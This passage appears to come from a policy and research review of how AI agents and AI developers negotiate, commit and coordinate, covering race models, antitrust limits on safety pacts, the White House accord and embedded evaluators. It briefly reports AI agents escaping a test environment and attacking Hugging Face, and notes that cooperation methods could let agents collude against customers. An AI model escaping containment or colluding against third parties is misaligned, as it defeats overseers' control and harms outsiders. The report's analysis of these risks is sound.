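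The study has no condition in which agents could make promises without enforcement, so it can't show how much a contract adds beyond talk alone. It also assumes that enforcement is free and perfect and that the mediator always follows its published rule. Real agents would have to pay for an enforcer and decide whether to trust it.

### Checking messages between agents

Two common standards connect AI agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024, links an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that these standards govern how messages travel but do not ensure that a negotiation ends in an efficient agreement or one that leaves both sides better off.

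They propose a layer of software between the agents that checks each message before delivering it. The designer first sets the rules of the negotiation, such as which types of message agents can send, whose turn it is and when the talks end, and the software tries to repair messages that break these rules. This makes the channel a mediated one, although the mediator enforces a procedure and has no say over the terms. The software checks only messages, so it wouldn't have stopped the agents in Yao and colleagues' resource game from ordering more than they had agreed.

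Albayaydh and Zhao tested two language models in 30 negotiations per condition. With free dialogue, about 97% of one model's negotiations and 93.3% of the other's succeeded. With a structured protocol, all of them did. These gaps are only one or two negotiations out of 30, so they could easily be due to chance. They looked much larger at first because the software that read the transcripts missed some agreements reached in free dialogue. Checking the messages made outcomes less variable for both models.

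Agents may not respond to good rules as theory predicts. In a second test, agents bid in a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent can do no better than bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. One model bid its exact value every time. The other usually came close but was exact in only 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the agent that valued it most. A third test, in which three agents had to divide goods fairly, succeeded only 4.2% of the time, and Albayaydh and Zhao report it as a failure of their setup.

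### Commitments made before bargaining begins

The ability to make binding commitments can also prevent agreement. Suppose two AI agents, Alice and Bob, must divide 100 units, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. If Bob irrevocably commits to demanding 70, and Alice finds out before committing to a demand, she does best to demand 30. Each therefore wants to commit first. If both commit to 70 before learning the other's demand, they get nothing, even though neither lied or misunderstood the payoffs.

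DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how advanced AI agents might create or avoid this situation. In the model, each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. The program can respond to the other agent's program. Bargaining proper begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. It ends either with compatible demands or with both agents locked into incompatible ones, in which case they fall back on their alternatives, which may include conflict.

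Before that point, an agent can commit to limits on its future program, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close a channel, such as a server that both agents trust, through which it would learn of the other's commitments. It can also wait while it thinks or develops better ways to commit.

Programs that respond to each other can be safer than fixed demands. Suppose Alice commits to demanding 70 but accepting 50 if her demand clashes with Bob's. If Bob does the same, each gets 50. If Bob instead commits to a fixed demand of 70, their demands still clash after she lowers hers to 50, and he gets nothing. Bob therefore has no reason to make that fixed demand, provided he knows about her program before he commits.

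An agent might refuse to listen until it can make a credible commitment of its own. Suppose Alice can't yet make her program credible. Bob could use the delay to commit to 70, but only if he expects her to see his commitment and give in. Alice can close her channel until she is ready, to try to show him that an early commitment won't influence her. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob may try the same thing. Both might then commit without seeing the other's demand, which is how the original clash arose.

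The model organises the problem but has not yet produced an experimentally testable prediction. It assumes that commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two agents interact, so reputation plays no explicit part. It deliberately does not assume that agents predict each other well enough to reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni thinks this omission is essential, and it is what allows incompatible commitments. The practical lesson for designers is to let agents see each other's proposed commitments before any becomes final.

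### When an agreement harms outsiders

Everything so far counts only the gains of the parties who agree, but an agreement can hurt people who had no part in it. Suppose two sellers can each supply a good at a cost of 40. One customer values it at 80 and another at 55. If the sellers compete, the price falls to about 40, both customers buy, and they gain a total of about 55. If the sellers agree to charge 80, only the first customer buys. The sellers then gain 40 and the customers gain nothing, so the total gain falls from about 55 to 40. The agreement is still efficient by the usual definition if only the sellers' gains are counted.

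Price-fixing is a social dilemma for sellers, since each would gain by undercutting the others. Methods that help agents cooperate in such dilemmas can therefore help them form a cartel, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could be used for this. Tewolde argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who loses, and lists collusion against third parties among the problems his group is now studying.

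The arrangements differ in how easily an outsider could stop a cartel. A contract needs an enforcer, and a mediator must know what it is doing for each side, so the enforcer or mediator could refuse to take part in price-fixing. Courts already generally refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts. Repeated interaction needs no third party, and it supported almost full cooperation once the less successful models had become rare. Refusing to enforce harmful contracts may therefore do little to stop agents that meet often from fixing prices. An experimenter can measure the harm by including customers in the game and reporting their gains separately from the sellers'.

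## When AI developers could agree on safety

A joint slowdown by AI developers, like a price-fixing cartel, requires rivals to hold back together, but it may benefit people outside the companies, because a catastrophe caused by unsafe AI would hurt them too. The developers may also gain, since each might prefer that all of them spend longer on testing. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to rivals and still face the risks they create. How much talking can help depends on whether a developer would want to slow down if it were sure its rivals would.

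### A dilemma or a coordination game

If each developer would rather race ahead even when the other slows down, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down is not credible. A promise may help in a stag hunt, where each would rather slow down if the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once developers think catastrophe is likely enough. In its model, two developers each choose whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it either wins or causes a catastrophe for both by losing control of its AI. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI finished affects the outcome.

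Suppose a developer's payoff is 1 if it wins, −1 if it loses to its rival, −9 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if both pause. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a developer that builds alone expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, which is more than it gets from a pause. If the chance is 20%, it expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is less.

| Who builds | Developer's expected payoff, 5% risk | Developer's expected payoff, 20% risk |
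|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| This developer only | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| The rival only | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both | −0.45 | −1.80 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a developer does better by building regardless of what its rival does, but if the chance is 20%, it does better by matching its rival. The best strategy changes at 10%, where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe. That threshold would be 50% if catastrophe were as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad.

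People who call the race a dilemma must therefore assume that decision-makers think catastrophe is unlikely, or not much worse than winning is good. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might value winning more if they hoped advanced AI would save them from ageing and death. People who call the race a coordination game must assume that decision-makers give catastrophe great weight, and that a developer building alone would face about the same risk as one in a race. But a lone builder might have time for more testing, which would lower its risk and make breaking an agreement more tempting. Developers who estimate the risk differently may also be playing different games. One that puts it at 5% would break an agreement that another, which puts it at 20%, would want to keep.

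Even in the stag hunt, a promise may not be enough. With a 20% risk, a developer should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause, and with an 11% risk the threshold is about 90%. Aumann's objection also applies. A developer that means to build gets −1 if its rival pauses and −1.8 if its rival builds, so it would promise to pause whatever it intended. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement.

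### When racing and pacing can both last

Developers can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a pause to a full race. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Both firms face a risk of disaster only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

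Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. Talk should be most useful in this middle range, where firms that are racing could all do better by switching to pacing together.

The risk depends only on the leader's capability. A firm that is behind can't make anyone safer by slowing down, so it tries to catch up. The leader can reduce the risk by pausing, and if the risk is great enough, it benefits from pausing even while its rival races.

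The firms may also disagree with the public about whether an agreement is worth having. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, but by 10% if both kept pace with safety research, which advances at half their full speed. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms would rather race unless that risk is above about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

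Faster safety research and greater concern for future profits both make pacing easier to sustain. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as a firm developing AI at full speed, so investing in safety research may not replace an agreement.

Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. An agreement that dealt only with premature deployment would not address these delays.

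### Whether rivals follow a cautious developer

If one developer could bind itself to slow down, its rivals might slow down too without signing an agreement. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of finishing first but leaves less for safety. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

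As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that a credible commitment to caution by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down, which can leave all of them better off. A likely reason is that when a firm's rival is slower, spending less on speed reduces the firm's chance of winning by less. The commitment needs to be binding because, once its rivals had slowed down, the first firm would generally gain by going faster than it had promised.

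Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that rivals may instead speed up when one developer slows down. In his model, their response depends on the size of the winner's prize relative to what each developer keeps if it survives without winning. When one of three developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times that amount, and speed up if it is worth less. A public commitment to caution could therefore make rivals go faster when the prize is relatively small.

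### How much the contest for the prize matters

Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each devote a fixed share of their computing power to making their AI more capable. A larger share gets a developer to the end sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and reaching the end earlier improves a developer's chances of winning it. A developer that is a year ahead of two equally fast rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third.

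In his main case, Gan assumed that developers working at full speed would finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. He then asked how much another month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, before a developer would accept the delay.

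Under a common rule that sets the same speed for all, delay only makes developers wait longer for the money, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A developer acting alone bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs a cut three times as large, or 0.0075. A month's delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required cut by another 0.075, to a total of about 0.083. This is 33 times the cut needed under the common rule.

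| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| One adopts the common-rule share and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Each takes account of all the hazard its research adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
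| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule lengthens the period from 18 to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. One developer's restraint achieves only 27% of that reduction. If all three pledged to follow the rule voluntarily, each would gain by speeding up again.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the developers already took full account of the hazard they create, removing the contest would eliminate only the last 39%. The average is 65%. When Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figures were 69%, 20% and 44%. The contest's large role is partly built into the model, because Gan set the contest's strength so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing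 power on capability research. In the model, developers also cannot change their speed in response to a rival's lead, and they earn nothing from customers along the way.

A pledge's effect also depends on what it covers. When Gan raised the share of computing power each developer put into safety research from 5% to 25%, the developers raced faster, putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowered it to 4.1%.

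If all the developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the speed a common rule would set, even without an agreement. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would make every system more dangerous, including its own. In practice, developers publish late and keep some results private. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

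### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

A pledge is more likely to hold if breaking it brings a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions and advance one step, or skip them, save money and advance 1.5 steps. The first to finish wins a prize far larger than anything the teams earn on the way, and teams that finish together share it. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

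Two careless teams finish sooner than two careful ones, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if they avoid disaster. Two careful teams therefore do better than two careless ones only when the chance of disaster is above a third. But a careless team beats a careful one to the whole prize. If a rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, a team does better by being careful only when the chance of disaster is above 78%.

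| Chance that a careless winner suffers disaster | Better for the two teams | What teams tend to do without commitments or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33–78% | Follow precautions | Skip precautions |
| Above 78% | Follow precautions | Follow precautions |

Han and colleagues then let teams commit to precautions before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both teams accept it, and a team's partner or an outside institution can punish the team for breaking it. Teams that refuse to commit face no punishment, but they can't take advantage of teams willing to commit, because those teams skip precautions when their partner refuses.

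In a simulated population of 100 teams, teams tended to copy strategies that did well. At low risk, most refused to commit and skipped precautions. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, most kept their commitments and punished partners that didn't. At higher risks, most followed precautions without committing. The option to commit therefore helped where teams faced a dilemma, and did not stop them from taking risks that benefited both partners.

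Punishment slows a cheat from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 steps, the punisher still advances 0.7 steps a round and stays ahead of the cheat. If it slows the punisher by a full step, the punisher stops and the cheat overtakes it, which helps explain why some cheats survived in that case. When an institution imposes the penalty instead, no partner is slowed by punishing, and the results were similar to those when punishing slowed partners only slightly.

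Han and colleagues warn that punishing all risk-taking would hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. But in their model, a disaster harms only the team that caused it. If a disaster also harmed the public, careless development could be undesirable well below the 33% threshold. They also assume that a partner or institution always knows when a team has broken its commitment, which real developers could not assume.

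### The chance of getting caught

Suppose a developer gains 3 by breaking a pledge and loses 10 if others find out. If the chance of detection is *p*, it expects to gain 3 − 10*p* by cheating, so it keeps the pledge only if *p* is at least 30%. If others can rely only on its own reports, *p* might be 5%, and it would gain 2.5 on average by cheating. More reports wouldn't change this, because a cheat can write whatever an honest developer would. If the channel also carried evidence, such as records of computer use that an inspector could check, *p* might rise to 50%, and the developer would lose 2 on average by cheating. Even weak checks can add up, since four independent inspections that each had a 10% chance of finding a violation would together have a 34% chance.

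Inspectors can also make mistakes. If they wrongly accused honest developers 10% of the time, with the same penalty, developers who kept the pledge would lose 1 on average. The chance of catching a cheat would then have to be at least 40% to deter cheating.

Slow detection makes cheating more profitable. If a developer gains 1 for every month it cheats unnoticed, it gains 3 in three months, as in the example. In nine months it gains 9, and deterring it would take at least a 90% chance of eventual detection. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. A channel that shows what developers are building internally should therefore support an agreement better than one that shows only the products they release.

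However, revealing capabilities may also increase the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states competing to use a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, and found that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects on risk. Rivals may feel less pressure to cut corners if they learn they are far apart, but more if they learn they are close. An inspector could reduce this problem by reporting whether each developer had kept its pledge without revealing how capable its systems were.

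A third party might also arrange the agreement. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a matchmaker that helps developers share computing power and data, and charges them a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe that their faster progress creates. Developers would not go around the matchmaker because it could exclude them from profitable deals later. This result assumes that direct deals are expensive to negotiate and verify, and that sharing is worth much more than the fee.

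### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race where they can see everything their rival does. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each participant chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money (worth £2), and participants who tied split the prize.

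A winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows average earnings over a race of expected length for people who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
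|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development has a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and a pair does slightly better if both are unsafe. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a stag hunt. People could also respond to each other, which changes the incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, among four simple strategies, starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90%, while strategies that start unsafe are stable at 10% and 60%.

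The main analysis covers 338 people from the second round onwards. They chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. This group was less safe, but the difference was only just statistically significant. It may also have causes other than the risk level, because this group played months later and included many more South Africans than the 60% group.

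The findings about competition come from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. For someone who had just chosen safe development and was in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused the response, because both players' choices also depended on earlier events in the race.

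The evidence that falling behind makes people choose unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development next. This association was statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

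The setback in this experiment also hurt only the person who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Participants might have been more careful if their rival's risks had threatened them too, or less careful if they had borne only part of the harm they caused.

Participants saw each of their rival's choices, so nobody could cheat unnoticed. But they couldn't exchange messages or make binding promises, and they could punish an unsafe rival only by developing unsafely themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later versions. Their experiment varied only the risk, so it can't show whether messages or binding promises would have led more pairs to develop safely.

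## The channels open to AI developers

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, AI developers can talk whenever they like, but they see little of what their rivals are building until it goes on sale. They have five main channels.

| Channel | Who hears | Who is identified | What holds a party to its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Everyone, including regulators and courts | The speaker | Mainly reputation |
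| Private talks | The rivals in the room | Everyone present | A contract, if the law allows one |
| Industry body | Its members | Members, though the body could hide who supplied a report | The body's own rules |
| Government-convened accord | Signatories, government and usually the public | The signatories | Whatever penalties the accord sets |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, and the public if it publishes | The developer, but not necessarily staff who talk | A contract with the evaluator |

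### Public offers to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects to have in place as its models grow more capable. The revision made any decision to pause depend on what its competitors did. By June, Anthropic had said in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

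A conditional offer suits a stag hunt, because the developer that makes it doesn't risk stopping alone. But if every developer says "we will if you will", they may all wait for another to start. Anthropic acknowledged in its essay that a credible pause would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

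OpenAI promises in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Charter doesn't make clear which projects qualify or how close they must be. A rival would therefore find it hard to rely on the promise, or to show that OpenAI had broken it.

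In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed a joint statement. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The statement let people at rival companies take a common position without waiting for their employers to negotiate one. It couldn't commit those employers to anything, and the signatories' goals may differ from those of their boards and investors.

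That month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents also escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in an essay on 12 September, along with AI's growing role in building its own successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

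- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). One developer could thus make an offer and another could match it within a day, without a meeting. OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny after July, so the timing doesn't show that the essay caused the pledge.

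The first step, admitting evaluators, was also the easiest for other developers to match. Evaluators can watch a developer's work without slowing it much, so a company doesn't give up its lead by being the only one to admit them. Amodei asked for coordination and government support to limit the speed of development, instead of committing Anthropic to slow down by itself.

### What competition law forbids

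Rivals who want to agree on limits would normally meet and negotiate, but competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements between rivals to limit output are usually in this category, and a joint promise to stop developing or releasing models looks like an agreement of this kind.

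The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they have adequate precautions. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme.

| Version | What the developers agree | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Little |
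| Pausing agreement | A contract to have models tested, report failures to each other and pause | Considerable; possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with one auditor, and pauses when it reports any developer's failure | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | Nothing; the law orders the pause | None |

The auditor in the third version resembles a mediator to which each party delegates its choice. The developers make no promises to each other, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement between them.

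Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish defection, but that each of these steps is also evidence of an agreement. The legal risk is therefore lowest when developers promise each other nothing, which is also when each has least reason to expect the others to stop.

Good motives may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. A court might be more lenient toward a pause that only a failed safety test could trigger, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't party to any transaction.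 But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and suits by states and private plaintiffs that federal agencies can't stop.

The first such suit was filed on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed the essay. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also cite the employees' letter as an early sign of coordination. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

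The plaintiffs treat a series of public statements as a negotiation. The companies could reply that they only expressed opinions, and Felstead notes that courts have not treated tacit coordination between rivals as a violation. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public and to avoid the specific terms that would make a promise useful to a rival.

### Exemptions and the fear of a cartel

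Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least permit them, with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to CBS News. That waiver wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

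American officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep new competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Department of Justice was nevertheless considering new guidance, and that Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Developers can also ask the department to state in advance, in a business-review letter, whether it would challenge a particular plan.

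These options give different amounts of protection. Congress can exempt an agreement from the law altogether. In guidance and review letters, an agency tells developers only how it intends to use its own powers, although a judge in a private suit may find these documents persuasive.

In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about threats, as opposed to prices, costs or business plans. Guidance for AI developers could make a similar distinction. Reports of model vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents resemble technical information about threats. Mondaq warns that talks about release dates, capabilities or the pace of development are closer to sharing prices, costs or business plans.

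Critics fear that AI developers could use safety talks as cover for a cartel. If developers agreed to release nothing new for a year, they could save on research and keep charging for old models, and customers would lose in the same way whether the motive was safety or profit. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the request for an exemption as "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company proposing to slow the race is currently winning it. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would burden newcomers most.

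That last objection also applies to a legal requirement, which Amodei considers the most effective way to pace development because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem but the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI developers and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

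Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, arguing that they have no expertise in safety and might then have to accept other social goals as excuses for reducing competition.

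Developers could reduce both the legal risk and the grounds for suspicion by changing what they agree on. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow down with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would look much more favourably on the research promise, but that promise would leave each developer as free to race as before.

### What an industry body can carry

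Rivals can also communicate through an organisation they set up together. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement between members, announced in March 2025. Felstead found very few public details of how that arrangement works.

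He thinks such a body is useful for general principles, joint policy statements and some exchange of information, while direct relationships allow deeper technical cooperation and binding commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a direct arrangement in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only already public models, so neither learned what the other was developing.

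An industry body can't hold outsiders to its standards, and xAI was not among its members in 2025. Members fund and run most industry bodies, so such a body may struggle to punish one of them. Secrecy may let members speak more openly, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether they are discussing security flaws or release dates.

### The White House accord

A government can bring in companies that would not join a rival's initiative. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it, they agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards and introduce four layers of control:

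- Internal controls track whether models behave as intended during training and deployment, especially where cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats are concerned.
- An internal team verifies that those controls work and fixes problems.
- Outside auditors check the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces remedies.

The accord gave the signatories a common standard and a government-approved reason to meet. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Gan points out that it also sets no limit on speed, so in his model its audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

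The signatories later set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. With these deadlines, outsiders can more easily check whether a company has kept its promise to hire an auditor, but they can tell much less about whether the auditor is able to find problems.

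Existing law might supply some of the missing enforcement. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If it treated breaking a safety pledge as deceiving customers, it could penalize companies for breaking even voluntary pledges. That would make pledges more credible, but it might lead companies to word them more vaguely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

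Auditors can report only on what they see, and until recently outsiders often tested a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the attack involved an internal research model during a test, which supports Apollo's argument.

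Anthropic began to carry out its September promise within about a month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

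NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
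|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR's right to object publicly matters because readers who know that something is missing can suspect the worst, as buyers do when a seller offers no proof of quality. A company that could remove material unnoticed would not face this suspicion. Earlier in the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

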